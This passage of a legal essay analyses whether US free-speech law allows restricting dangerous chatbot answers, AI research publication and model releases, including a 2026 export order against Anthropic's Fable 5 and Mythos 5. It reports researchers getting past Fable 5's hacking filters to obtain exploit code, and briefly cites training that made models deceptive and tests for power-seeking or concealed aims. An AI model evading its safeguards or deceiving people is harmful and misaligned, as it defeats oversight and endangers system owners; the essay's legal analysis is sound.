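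He is confident only about the exception for known criminals. He supports the exception for extraordinary harm tentatively, because it would suppress valuable research and might interfere with work on defences more than it hindered attackers. But he expects judges to allow such restrictions anyway, and would rather give them a narrow rule than have them declare all technical instructions unprotected conduct. He would not ask judges to estimate the probability of an attack, because he thinks nobody can do that reliably.

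Leaving out probability avoids the arithmetic that made Posner's equation dangerous, but it may also let the government exaggerate risks. A legislature could call almost any virology fact a step towards a pandemic. Volokh's requirement that the information be substantially helpful is therefore essential. Under it, the fact that cyanide is poisonous would remain protected, no matter how many people a poisoner hoped to kill.

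The exception for extraordinary harm would also be hard to justify under the Supreme Court's requirement of a long tradition of restricting such speech, a requirement that was less clear in 2005. Volokh can cite nineteenth-century law for punishing advice to a known criminal, but there is no comparable tradition of suppressing science because it might help a stranger kill thousands. In *Chiles*, the justices also refused to combine several narrow traditions into one broad category. A court that wanted to uphold a ban on weapon instructions might find it easier to apply strict scrutiny leniently, as the Supreme Court did in *Burson*, than to recognize this exception.

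Under either approach, a rule about biological weapons is easier to justify than one about hacking. Most cyberattacks cause financial losses and do not kill tens of thousands of people, and defenders need detailed information about software flaws to repair them.

### How a chatbot differs from a book

Paladin could not know who would buy *Hit Man*, and a scientist cannot choose who reads a published paper. A chatbot answers one person at a time, often after a long conversation in which that person explains their goal. It can also correct the user's mistakes and adapt its advice to the equipment they have, so it could be much more useful than a library to someone with little training.

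The same features let the company treat users differently. It could offer advanced biology help only to people who prove they work at a recognised laboratory, and suspend the account of anyone who describes a planned attack. Because a narrower rule might work, these options weaken the government's case for a total ban, even under *Burson*, but strengthen its case for a rule limited to unverified users. The company would still misjudge some users, particularly amateurs and students at small colleges, and some people would stop asking sensitive questions if they had to give their names. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of this control.

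### Four ways to write the rule

A legislature could restrict dangerous answers in at least four ways. Each rule would restrict different speech and need different evidence that AI adds to the danger from books, websites and other public sources. The table assumes courts treat the answers as protected speech.

| Draft | Speech it restricts | Likely test | Evidence of added danger |
|---|---|---|---|
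| Ban on a topic | Every answer on the subject, including history, medicine and policy | Strict scrutiny | That even general answers add to the danger, which is almost certainly untrue |
| Ban on material help | Detailed answers that make an attack substantially easier | Strict scrutiny, unless the company knows that the user is planning a crime | Trials comparing people who have the model with people who have only public sources |
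| Duty of reasonable safeguards | Answers that the company blocks in order to comply | Intermediate scrutiny for security and access rules; probably strict scrutiny for compulsory refusals | A well-supported forecast that the model could help attackers and that the safeguards would hinder them |
| Liability after harm | Answers that contributed to an attack, and others that the company withholds for fear of lawsuits | Disputed; probably strict scrutiny if the claim depends on what the chatbot wrote | Proof that the attacker used the model and that its help made a difference |

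#### A ban on a topic

A law that stopped chatbots from discussing how viruses become more infectious would be easy to understand and fairly easy for AI companies to obey. But it would also stop a nurse from using a chatbot to learn about an outbreak, and a voter from asking one whether the government should pay for risky virus research. Since encyclopedias contain much of the same information, the government could not show that most of the forbidden answers added any danger.

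The government can draw a little hope from Justice Elena Kagan's separate opinion in *Chiles*. She suggested that courts might not need to apply strict scrutiny to a content-based law on medical speech if the law favoured no viewpoint and raised no realistic fear that officials were suppressing ideas. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined her, and they left the question for a later case. A ban on a topic such as virus research would be a poor test of the idea, because citizens kept ignorant of the research could not criticise the officials who fund it.

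#### A ban on material help

A better draft would forbid answers that substantially increase an untrained person's ability to make a weapon capable of killing thousands. It would not restrict general science and could exempt verified researchers. It fits Volokh's exception for extraordinary harm and would be the outright ban most likely to survive strict scrutiny.

Whether the government may ban these instructions depends on what counts as substantial help. North Dakota's law against helping criminals requires courts to consider whether the help was readily and lawfully available from others, and Congress could write a similar baseline into a law on AI. If a controlled trial showed that an AI system gave no advantage over a search engine, the government would have little basis for the ban. An answer is also hard to judge in isolation, because an attacker may ask fifty innocent-looking questions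 and combine the answers. A law that applied to whole conversations would deal with this better, but it would push companies to monitor what their users write.

The evidence available in late 2026 may still be too weak for such a ban to survive strict scrutiny. If larger trials produced strong enough evidence, a court should be much more willing to uphold this version than a topic ban.

#### A duty of reasonable safeguards

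A legislature could require companies to take reasonable care that their models don't help people cause mass casualties, rather than forbid particular answers. California's SB 1047 took roughly this approach. Its defenders in Lawfare expected courts to apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

After *Chiles*, it is harder to defend a rule just by calling it a safety duty. NetChoice, a trade group that often sues states over internet laws, argues in *SCOTUS to Colorado* that the decision means governments can't relabel online speech as conduct. That reading is correct but limited, because many safeguards are not speech rules. A company can secure its model against theft and test it before release without withholding any lawful answers. Checking users' identities does burden readers, but the Supreme Court accepted age checks under intermediate scrutiny in *Paxton*.

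A court should be more suspicious if the only way to satisfy the duty is to make the model refuse certain questions. Lyons (2026) argues in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability* that a claim over chatbot design is content-based if the alleged harm comes entirely from the chatbot's words, whatever the lawyers call it. By the same reasoning, requiring a model to refuse to explain a virus is a content-based restriction. The word "reasonable" is also vague, so a cautious company may block whole subjects to be safe. The legislature could reduce this risk by listing approved safeguards and protecting a company that adopted them from liability for an unexpected answer.

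#### Liability after harm

Under the last draft, victims or prosecutors could take a company to court only after its model had helped someone carry out an attack. *Chiles* gives this approach some support. Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits, and the justices replied that a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury and a breach of duty that caused it. Those requirements can leave speakers some breathing room, whereas Colorado could punish a counsellor who had harmed nobody.

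Volokh doubts that imposing liability only after harm occurs makes much constitutional difference. The threat of a ruinous lawsuit may silence a speaker just as the threat of prison would, and the Supreme Court has usually treated the two alike. He also objects on economic grounds to making speakers pay for the damage their information causes. Because useful information spreads, its author collects only part of its value to society, and an author who had to pay for all of the harm would publish too little. An AI company that charged for each answer would keep more of the value, but it would still earn nothing extra if an answer led to a new vaccine.

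The threat of damages would also do too little to deter a true catastrophe, because no AI company could pay them in full. If an AI-assisted pandemic killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion. A company that would be bankrupt after the first few thousand deaths has no further financial reason to prevent the rest. Liability could give companies a reason to prevent smaller attacks, and the evidence from those cases could help a legislature justify a narrow ban on material help. But a legislature that feared mass death would still need a rule that applied before the attack.

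## May the government keep dangerous AI research secret?

A scientific paper about AI is plainly speech, which may not be true of a chatbot's answer or a file of model weights. A person writes it for other people to learn from and argue with. If the government bans a paper, its lawyers can hardly call the paper a product. They must also defend a prior restraint, the kind of restriction American courts trust least. Critics cannot check officials' claims about a paper nobody is allowed to read, and the harm officials fear depends on what strangers might later do with it.

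### Troopships and the Pentagon Papers

Jay Near published a Minneapolis newspaper that accused officials of protecting gangsters, often in antisemitic terms. A Minnesota court shut it down under a state law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down that law by five votes to four. It said the main purpose of press freedom was to prevent restraints before publication, but it allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper in wartime from printing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". An enemy who learns a sailing date can sink the ship within days, and public debate can't prevent that.

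Forty years later, the Nixon administration tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam. The government lost in the U.S. Supreme Court by six votes to three in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). In a very short unsigned opinion, the Court held that the government had not met its "heavy burden" of justifying a prior restraint. All nine justices also wrote separately.

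The words lawyers usually quote as the test come from an opinion by Justice Potter Stewart that only Justice Byron White joined. Stewart was convinced that the government was right about some of the documents, but he voted against it because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people."

Justice William Brennan was stricter. According to *Classified documents*, an entry in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, he wanted proof that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troopship already at sea. He also gave the example of a nuclear holocaust. In a separate opinion, White warned that newspapers that defeat an injunction may still face criminal charges for what they print.

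### The hydrogen-bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy the manuscript of Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" and asked it to check the technical details. Morland, a freelance writer, had used public sources and interviews with scientists and department employees to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates.

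The department replied that a significant part of the article was already secret by law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, and on producing special nuclear material or using it to generate energy, unless the government has declassified it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a student who has never seen a government document. Lawyers call this the "born secret" rule, and it is unusual because most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The Act makes it a crime to communicate Restricted Data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation, and it lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a person who is about to do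 so.

Officials offered to help rewrite the secret passages, but the magazine refused, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication on 9 March and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before.

Warren worried that Morland's article would let a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many talented scientists. But basic ideas can be surprisingly hard to find. In the late 1930s, a French team left an elementary step out of its equations for a nuclear chain reaction, and no physicist noticed for about a year. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped design the first atomic bombs, swore that the public literature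 did not reveal the design Morland described. Warren agreed, although he accepted that some of the information had appeared in scattered places. The magazine said that citizens needed the article to judge whether government secrecy was worthwhile, but Warren saw no plausible reason why they needed the technical details for that.

He then considered the "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously damage press freedom, but people can repeal a bad law or correct a judge's error. If he wrongly allowed publication, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He ruled that publishing the article was comparable to revealing troop movements in wartime, and that the government had met Stewart's test.

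Warren reasoned much as the Court had in *Dennis*, but about a larger harm. He never estimated how likely the article was to lead to a nuclear war. For that to happen, a country without the bomb would have had to want one, get it sooner because of Morland's article, and then fight a war that it would otherwise have avoided. Warren found *immediate* damage only by counting the faster spread of bomb-making ability as the damage. On that reading, almost any useful weapons science does immediate damage when it is published. Stewart had refused to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers although he agreed with the government that some of them should not be published.

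The secret was already coming out. In a June 1979 recording from Minnesota Public Radio, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said the Milwaukee Sentinel had sent a reporter to public libraries for a week and then printed his article on thermonuclear weapons. The injunction barred Knoll from saying whether the article was accurate. *The United States vs. The Progressive* quotes an affidavit whose signatories located the basic "secret" in eleven lines of Morland's manuscript and thought many competent scientists might be able to work it out from public documents.

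In September, before an appeals court had ruled, the Press Connection, a small Madison newspaper, printed a letter describing the bomb's design. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November, as MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* recounts. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

### What authority does the case have today?

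A trial judge's opinion binds no other court, and Warren had granted only a preliminary injunction, which depends partly on a prediction of who will win. The born-secret rule remains in force because the Supreme Court has never ruled on it, and Mark and Scher know of no other decision that directly addresses it. A government lawyer could cite *Progressive* to show that one judge thought the possibility of a remote catastrophe justified a prior restraint. The other side would reply that the article was published within months and the annihilation Warren feared did not follow.

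The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI. Zhang and Henderson think that a chatbot that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb could be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced them together from public sources. Model weights that anyone can download might be born secret if users could extract such information from them. Zhang and Henderson also note that Warren more or less assumed the magazine had reason to expect injury once he had found the information dangerous. An AI company that has publicly warned about its models' nuclear risks would find it even harder to deny that it had reason to expect injury.

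But the Act covers only nuclear information. Someone who finds a better way to train a dangerous AI system has not created Restricted Data, so the government would need a new law to keep the method secret.

### An Atomic Energy Act for algorithms

In Mark and Scher's version of that law, Congress would authorise agencies to classify certain kinds of AI research, including work done outside government, and people who published it would face penalties like those for revealing other classified information. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and advances in algorithms to nuclear science. They think that existing statutes give no agency this power and that courts would require clear permission from Congress.

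*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict research on AI algorithms and on more efficient AI chips. It would treat work on particular applications, such as medicine, differently if the work did not advance general abilities. The treaty cites the born-secret rule as a precedent. The First Amendment would still apply if the United States signed. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), a case about protest signs outside embassies, the Supreme Court repeated that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress from the Constitution's limits.

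Mark and Scher expect courts to protect AI research in universities, and probably in companies too, though perhaps less strongly. Classifying a paper does not by itself stop anyone from printing it. The Pentagon Papers, for example, were already classified when the New York Times obtained them. If the government seeks an injunction to enforce the classification, it will have to meet Stewart's test. Mark and Scher conclude that only hard evidence could justify an order against AI research. They find no clear precedent for imposing one because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human existence. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, which comes from the same project, describes the analysis as a starting point for future work.

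The comparison with nuclear secrets has weaknesses that matter in court. When Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, the bomb had already destroyed two cities, and the government itself had run the research, whereas companies and universities in many countries do AI research. The design of a hydrogen bomb is useful for little except building one, but a cheaper method of training AI would help a hospital as well as a reckless developer. A law that classified "advances in AI algorithms" could therefore restrict a large part of computer science, and researchers would have trouble knowing when they had broken the law.

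Congress could instead punish publication afterwards, as White suggested. This would avoid the special test for prior restraints, but under *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), a state can generally punish people for publishing true information they obtained lawfully only if the punishment serves an interest of the highest order. Mark and Scher say such prosecutions are rare partly because a public trial can reveal more secrets. Prosecution would also come too late to keep a catastrophic algorithm secret.

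### Who made the discovery?

The government has the most power over research it owns. Employees and contractors accept secrecy rules in return for access to classified work. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had published without the agency's review, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. Officials also have some control over federally funded university scientists, because an agency can make secrecy a condition of a grant before the work starts. But the agency cannot freely use the grant to control what those scientists say outside the project.

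An AI developer that hides its training methods from competitors raises no First Amendment problem, and courts will usually enforce its employees' promises of confidentiality. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court allowed a political consultant to sue newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then named him. But such a promise binds only the person who made it. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Court protected a radio host who broadcast a phone call that a stranger had illegally recorded. A journalist who received a leaked training method would cite that case, though the ruling relied on the call's importance to the public. *Vullo* would be relevant if officials threatened a company to make it keep quiet.

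A researcher who discovers a method on her own, like Bernstein with his encryption program, has not promised anyone to keep it secret. The Atomic Energy Act is almost unique in restricting what such people may disclose. The nearest equivalent, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, lets the patent office order an inventor to keep an invention secret, but it mainly affects people who have applied for a patent. A born-secret rule for AI would be most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge when applied to independent researchers, who are also the people the government cannot silence through contracts or grant conditions.

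### Secrecy without a court order

Scientists sometimes agree to hold back dangerous results. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health funded both projects. That December a federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the editors delayed the papers, and in January 2012 leading flu researchers paused this kind of work.

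A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication, partly because nobody had a practical way of giving the details only to scientists who needed them. In March, after seeing revised papers, the American board reversed its position and voted to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared by the end of June. The Dutch government did use legal force, requiring Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent his final paper to *Science*. If an American judge had banned the papers in December on the board's advice, the board's vote three months later would have undercut the ban.

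AI companies faced a similar choice in November 2026. Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers, after sharing drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government. One paper describes a theoretical attack. Reviewers told NPR, for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that it would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. There was no good reason to suppress that result, but rumours about it had frightened people before it came out. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a draft, told the public on his own initiative that Bitcoin was safe. He asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

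Other discoveries remain secret. Gongora reports in *Digital security* that leading AI companies privately told the government about weaknesses in codes in use today. The head of the internet security company Cloudflare said that AI companies had briefed him but that he could not yet give details. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency called one finding "valid" but withheld the specifics. None of these accounts mentions a court order.

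It makes sense to publish an attack that nobody can carry out but withhold one that might work on a bank's current systems. Software companies similarly often keep security flaws secret until customers can install a fix. Here the fix will take years, since Britain wants its most important services to switch to newer encryption by 2031 and the rest by 2035. Voluntary secrecy also leaves the public dependent on what a few companies and agencies choose to reveal. MeriTalk reports in *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* that two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing on AI and encryption.

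These episodes would make it harder for the government to get an injunction. A judge would want to know whether officials had first asked the researcher to delay the paper or remove the most dangerous pages. The government could answer by showing that the researcher had refused such a request, as *The Progressive* did.

### Could an AI paper do immediate damage?

Suppose a researcher writes a paper showing how to train a frontier model for $10 million instead of $1 billion, and officials fear that some of the people who could now afford one will build systems that nobody can control. The fear may be reasonable, but the paper would hurt no one on the day it appeared, and the government would have time to stop a training run that used the method. The danger is like that of Morland's article and very unlike that of publishing a ship's sailing date. The government could win under Warren's reading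 of "immediate", which counts the faster spread of a capability as damage. It should lose under Stewart's words and would certainly lose under Brennan's.

The government would have a much better case against a paper whose readers could do the damage almost at once. An example would be a one-page recipe that turns a model already on thousands of home computers into an agent that breaks into hospitals and power stations and copies itself faster than anyone can delete it. Monitoring data centres wouldn't help, because nobody would need one to follow the recipe. If government scientists had tested the recipe on an isolated network and seen it work every time, they could predict the result with nearly the certainty Stewart demanded. A judge should probably grant that order. It should cover only the recipe, as Warren's covered only the technical passages, so that the researcher could still tell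 people that the weakness exists.

Most real disputes would involve far less evidence. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated destruction comparable to the bomb's. The incidents OpenAI has disclosed since then would support an injunction only if experts could connect them to the method in the paper and to much greater harm. A judge might also struggle to choose between experts. Warren considered appointing a panel but decided it would only add to the opinions he already had. He ruled for the government, partly because wrongly allowing publication could be fatal. Under Stewart's test, however, doubt about the damage is a reason to allow publication.

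### When others can find the same thing

A judge should also ask whether an order would keep the secret. In *Nebraska Press*, the Supreme Court rejected the order against newspapers partly because rumours would spread anyway in a town of 850 people. AI researchers are a larger community, but they read the same papers and work on the same problems, so they may discover a suppressed method independently. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups outside the reach of American courts each have a 10% chance per year of doing so. The chance that at least one succeeds is then about 65% within one year and 88% within two. AI systems that can do research would make independent discovery more likely.

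Censorship can also give clues about what is being hidden. When the government sued *The Progressive*, it signaled to foreign weapons scientists that Morland was on the right track. Cloudflare's head gave a similar clue when he advised people to assume that the new discoveries affected RSA and elliptic curve cryptography, two of the most widely used systems. Users needed the warning, but it also showed attackers which systems to study.

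A delay can still be valuable. Mark and Scher recount how the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld results that might have helped Nazi Germany build an atomic bomb. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The physicists kept their result secret voluntarily, and the secret lasted long enough partly because the Germans made a mistake.

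The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. Banks can replace a weak code before the attack becomes public, and health officials can prepare for a new strain of flu. There is no comparable fix for a method of building uncontrollable AI. Governments could use the time to limit access to chips, and researchers could look for ways to make such systems safe, though they would make slower progress if they could not read about the method. People who thought the danger exaggerated could not publicly explain why, just as Knoll could not say whether a newspaper had printed the truth about the bomb.

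Zhang and Henderson raise a similar doubt about nuclear secrets. They suggest that if ordinary people can use AI models to reconstruct those secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate on what happens after someone has the information. For AI research, that would mean controlling chips, training runs and the release of finished models.

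## May the government require approval before a model is released?

A law that kept an AI model off the market until a regulator approved it could resemble the American licensing of drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, which people don't generally consider censorship. It could also resemble the licensing systems that several states and cities once used to censor films.

The question became urgent on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone.

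### Film censors and park permits

In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), the Supreme Court contrasted building permits with an Ohio suburb's permits for newspaper vending boxes on public sidewalks. Officials can't easily control the news through the building permit a newspaper needs for its printing plant, but the mayor could refuse a vending box on nearly any ground he considered reasonable. The Court let a newspaper challenge the vending-box rule without first applying for a permit, because a paper that needs the mayor's goodwill may soften its coverage of him without anyone being able to prove it.

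Where officials examine the speech itself, the law must also protect applicants against delay. In 1962 Ronald Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* in Baltimore without submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court still reversed his conviction in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), because an exhibitor whose film the board refused had to start a lawsuit himself and might wait months for a ruling. The Court said a state may require people to submit films in advance only if:

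- the censor has to prove that the film is unprotected speech;
- the censor must approve the film or go to court within a short period fixed by law;
- any ban before a judge rules merely preserves the existing situation, for as short a time as possible;
- the court decides promptly.

Maryland added these safeguards and went on licensing films until 1981. The Supreme Court later gave some idea of what counts as a short delay. In *Teitel Film v. Cusack* (1968), it ruled that Chicago's censors could not take 50 to 57 days before going to court. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), it gave customs officers 14 days to start a case over imported pictures and the trial court 60 more to decide it.

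Permit systems that apply regardless of content need fewer procedural safeguards. Chicago required a permit for any park event of more than 50 people. Organisers of rallies for legalising marijuana, who had received some permits but not others, argued that the *Freedman* rules should apply. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the requirement did not depend on content and covered picnics and football games too. Chicago therefore did not have to go to court to justify refusing a permit or carry the burden of proof. But even a content-neutral permit system needs standards definite enough for a judge to check whether officials followed them. Chicago's officials could refuse only on listed grounds, had to decide within 28 days and had to give reasons.

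In the lead opinion in *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), three justices required that licensing of sex shops and adult cinemas include a deadline for the city's decision and prompt court review, but they would have let the city leave the applicant to start the lawsuit and carry the burden of proof. They reasoned that Dallas was not judging individual films and that a business whose livelihood depends on a licence has good reason to sue. An AI company with billions of dollars at stake has at least as much reason to sue.

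### Could a model licence be lawful?

Mark and Scher think the government could require approval before a model is released. They borrow staged approval from drug regulation and, from nuclear regulation, a requirement that developers build in protection against accidents, such as isolating a system from outside networks. They call such a licence an "administrative prior restraint". They think courts will accept it if the law sets clear standards, the regulator decides quickly, a court can review the decision and the government has to justify a refusal.

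They also argue that safety tests mostly examine conduct, such as whether a model seeks power or conceals its aims. They contrast this with DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that changes the subject when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests.

Mark and Scher admit that this line is hard to draw, because language models act by producing text and testers judge them by reading it. Training a model to pass one test can change its other answers. They cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code sometimes made them give malicious and deceptive answers in unrelated conversations. A compulsory safety test could similarly shift a model's political answers unintentionally.

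They expect courts to treat some tests, such as those for bioweapon instructions, as content-based. The licence would then have to survive strict scrutiny, which they consider difficult but possible. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money and said a law can be narrowly tailored without being "perfectly tailored".

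Mark and Scher want companies to prove that a model is safe before selling it, as drug makers do with drugs. That conflicts with *Freedman*, which requires the government to prove that it may stop the speech. The two rules give opposite results when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the best tests suggest a 40% chance (an invented figure) that a model can help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. The model would stay off the market if the developer had to prove it safe, but it could be released if the government had to prove it more likely than not dangerous.

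Congress could split the burden by requiring the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, and the regulator to prove the danger. Some advocates of licensing seem to favour this split, since they demand that the government justify a refusal. But such a licence would be weaker than the drug licence they use as a model, under which a regulator can refuse a drug simply because nobody has shown that it is safe.

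The *Freedman* safeguards also cover only the procedure officials must follow, so Maryland's censors still needed a lawful ground for banning a film, such as obscenity. Nearly all of a frontier model's answers are lawful. If courts treat them as protected speech, a regulator who blocks the whole model because of a few dangerous answers will have to explain why a filter or a limited release would not be enough.

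Some parts of a licence are much easier to defend. A certificate that a company has secured its weights against thieves and can switch the model off resembles a building permit. Rules for AI agents that send commands to other machines may also be fairly safe. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a registration requirement for a company selling software that signalled when to trade currency futures, because the company had advertised that customers should follow the signals mechanically. The signals set off trades and were not meant to inform anyone's thinking. But an official who types questions into a chatbot and decides whether the public may see the answers is doing much the same work as the film board. Congress would do well to put the two kinds of approval in separate provisions, so that a court could strike down one and keep the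 other.

### What happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small group of trusted organisations, for use in defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's filters. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

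On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter restricting access to both models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Anthropic had to apply for a licence "until further notice" before sending either model abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not order Anthropic to stop serving Americans, but the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that it therefore had to disable both models for all customers.

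Lutnick gave legal grounds but no factual ones. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. One is a provision of export law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

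The government's reasons became public through other people. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that weaker public models could do everything the bypass exposed, and that every model it tested, including some much less capable ones, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Even in Sacks's account, the danger was hacking, so the episode is a better test of the procedure for stopping a model than of a catastrophic-risk argument.

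On 26 June a second letter let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again but, as Fortune (2026) reported, did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew the order's controls on both models after 18 days, in a 30 June post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

Some accounts give other dates. Mayer Brown puts one week between the two letters instead of two. Thubron writes in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Anthropic had already restored Fable 5 with nationality checks while the order was in force, which contradicts the company's timeline. Whether Anthropic could check nationality matters legally because, if it could, it would have been responsible for cutting off Americans.

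### Was the order a prior restraint?

The free speech organisation FIRE argued that the controls worked as a prior restraint or a licensing system, because Anthropic needed the government's approval to operate an "expressive" system (*Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!*, The Eternally Radical Idea newsletter, 2026). FIRE also objected that officials had not told the public what the threat was or which law they were using.

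The claim depends on the unsettled question of whether a model's answers are speech. Even if they are, foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, but foreign students and workers in the United States do, and the order applied to them directly. The government would say that it had left American users alone. But Anthropic had one Friday evening to separate foreigners from everyone else among hundreds of millions of people, and American users could cite *Smith v. California*, in which the Supreme Court considered what a bookseller facing punishment would predictably take off the shelves.

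If a court agreed that speech was at stake, the government would argue that *Thomas* should apply rather than *Freedman*, because its concern was nationality and hacking ability, not ideas. That argument is reasonable for software that breaks into computers but weaker for a model's explanations of how to break into them. The order would also be hard to defend under *Thomas*, because Lutnick named no test that Anthropic could pass to get its licence. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked him what criteria and evidence he had used, whether other models had the same ability and who would decide when to restore access. Their letter, published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026), shows how little a judge would have had to review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed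 the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Courts still enforce the rule against unlimited discretion. The Eternally Radical Idea reports that in June 2026 a federal judge blocked a Nassau County law against protests near places of worship, partly because police had no standards for deciding what violated it.

The closest precedent, a 1999 appeals court ruling for Daniel Bernstein in the encryption case, concerned the same body of export rules. The panel found that the licensing system gave officials boundless discretion and lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application, but they could refer it to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The opinion has no legal force and concerned source code, but its criticisms of the procedure would still fit an order that applies "until further notice".

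The order also affected what Fable 5 would say after it returned. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledges that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Users lost some lawful answers, much as audiences lost material when a film censor demanded cuts, and no court had decided whether the danger justified the loss.

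Rozenshtein criticised the order mainly for its lack of standards. He found its legal basis plausible on its face but thought Congress should create a proper process if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off. He also noted that controls on the weights could bar some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* went further and concluded that a company now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. That is too broad a conclusion to draw from a single order, especially one the government soon withdrew.

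### Did export law allow it?

A court could have struck down the order without mentioning the First Amendment. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. Export rules treat releasing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as an export. But someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights or code, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

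The government's best reply is that a competitor can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and using the answers to train its own. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories do this. The essay responds that engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the country exclude object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answer one. The essay also notes that the provision on military intelligence covers particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order applied to foreigners from any country.

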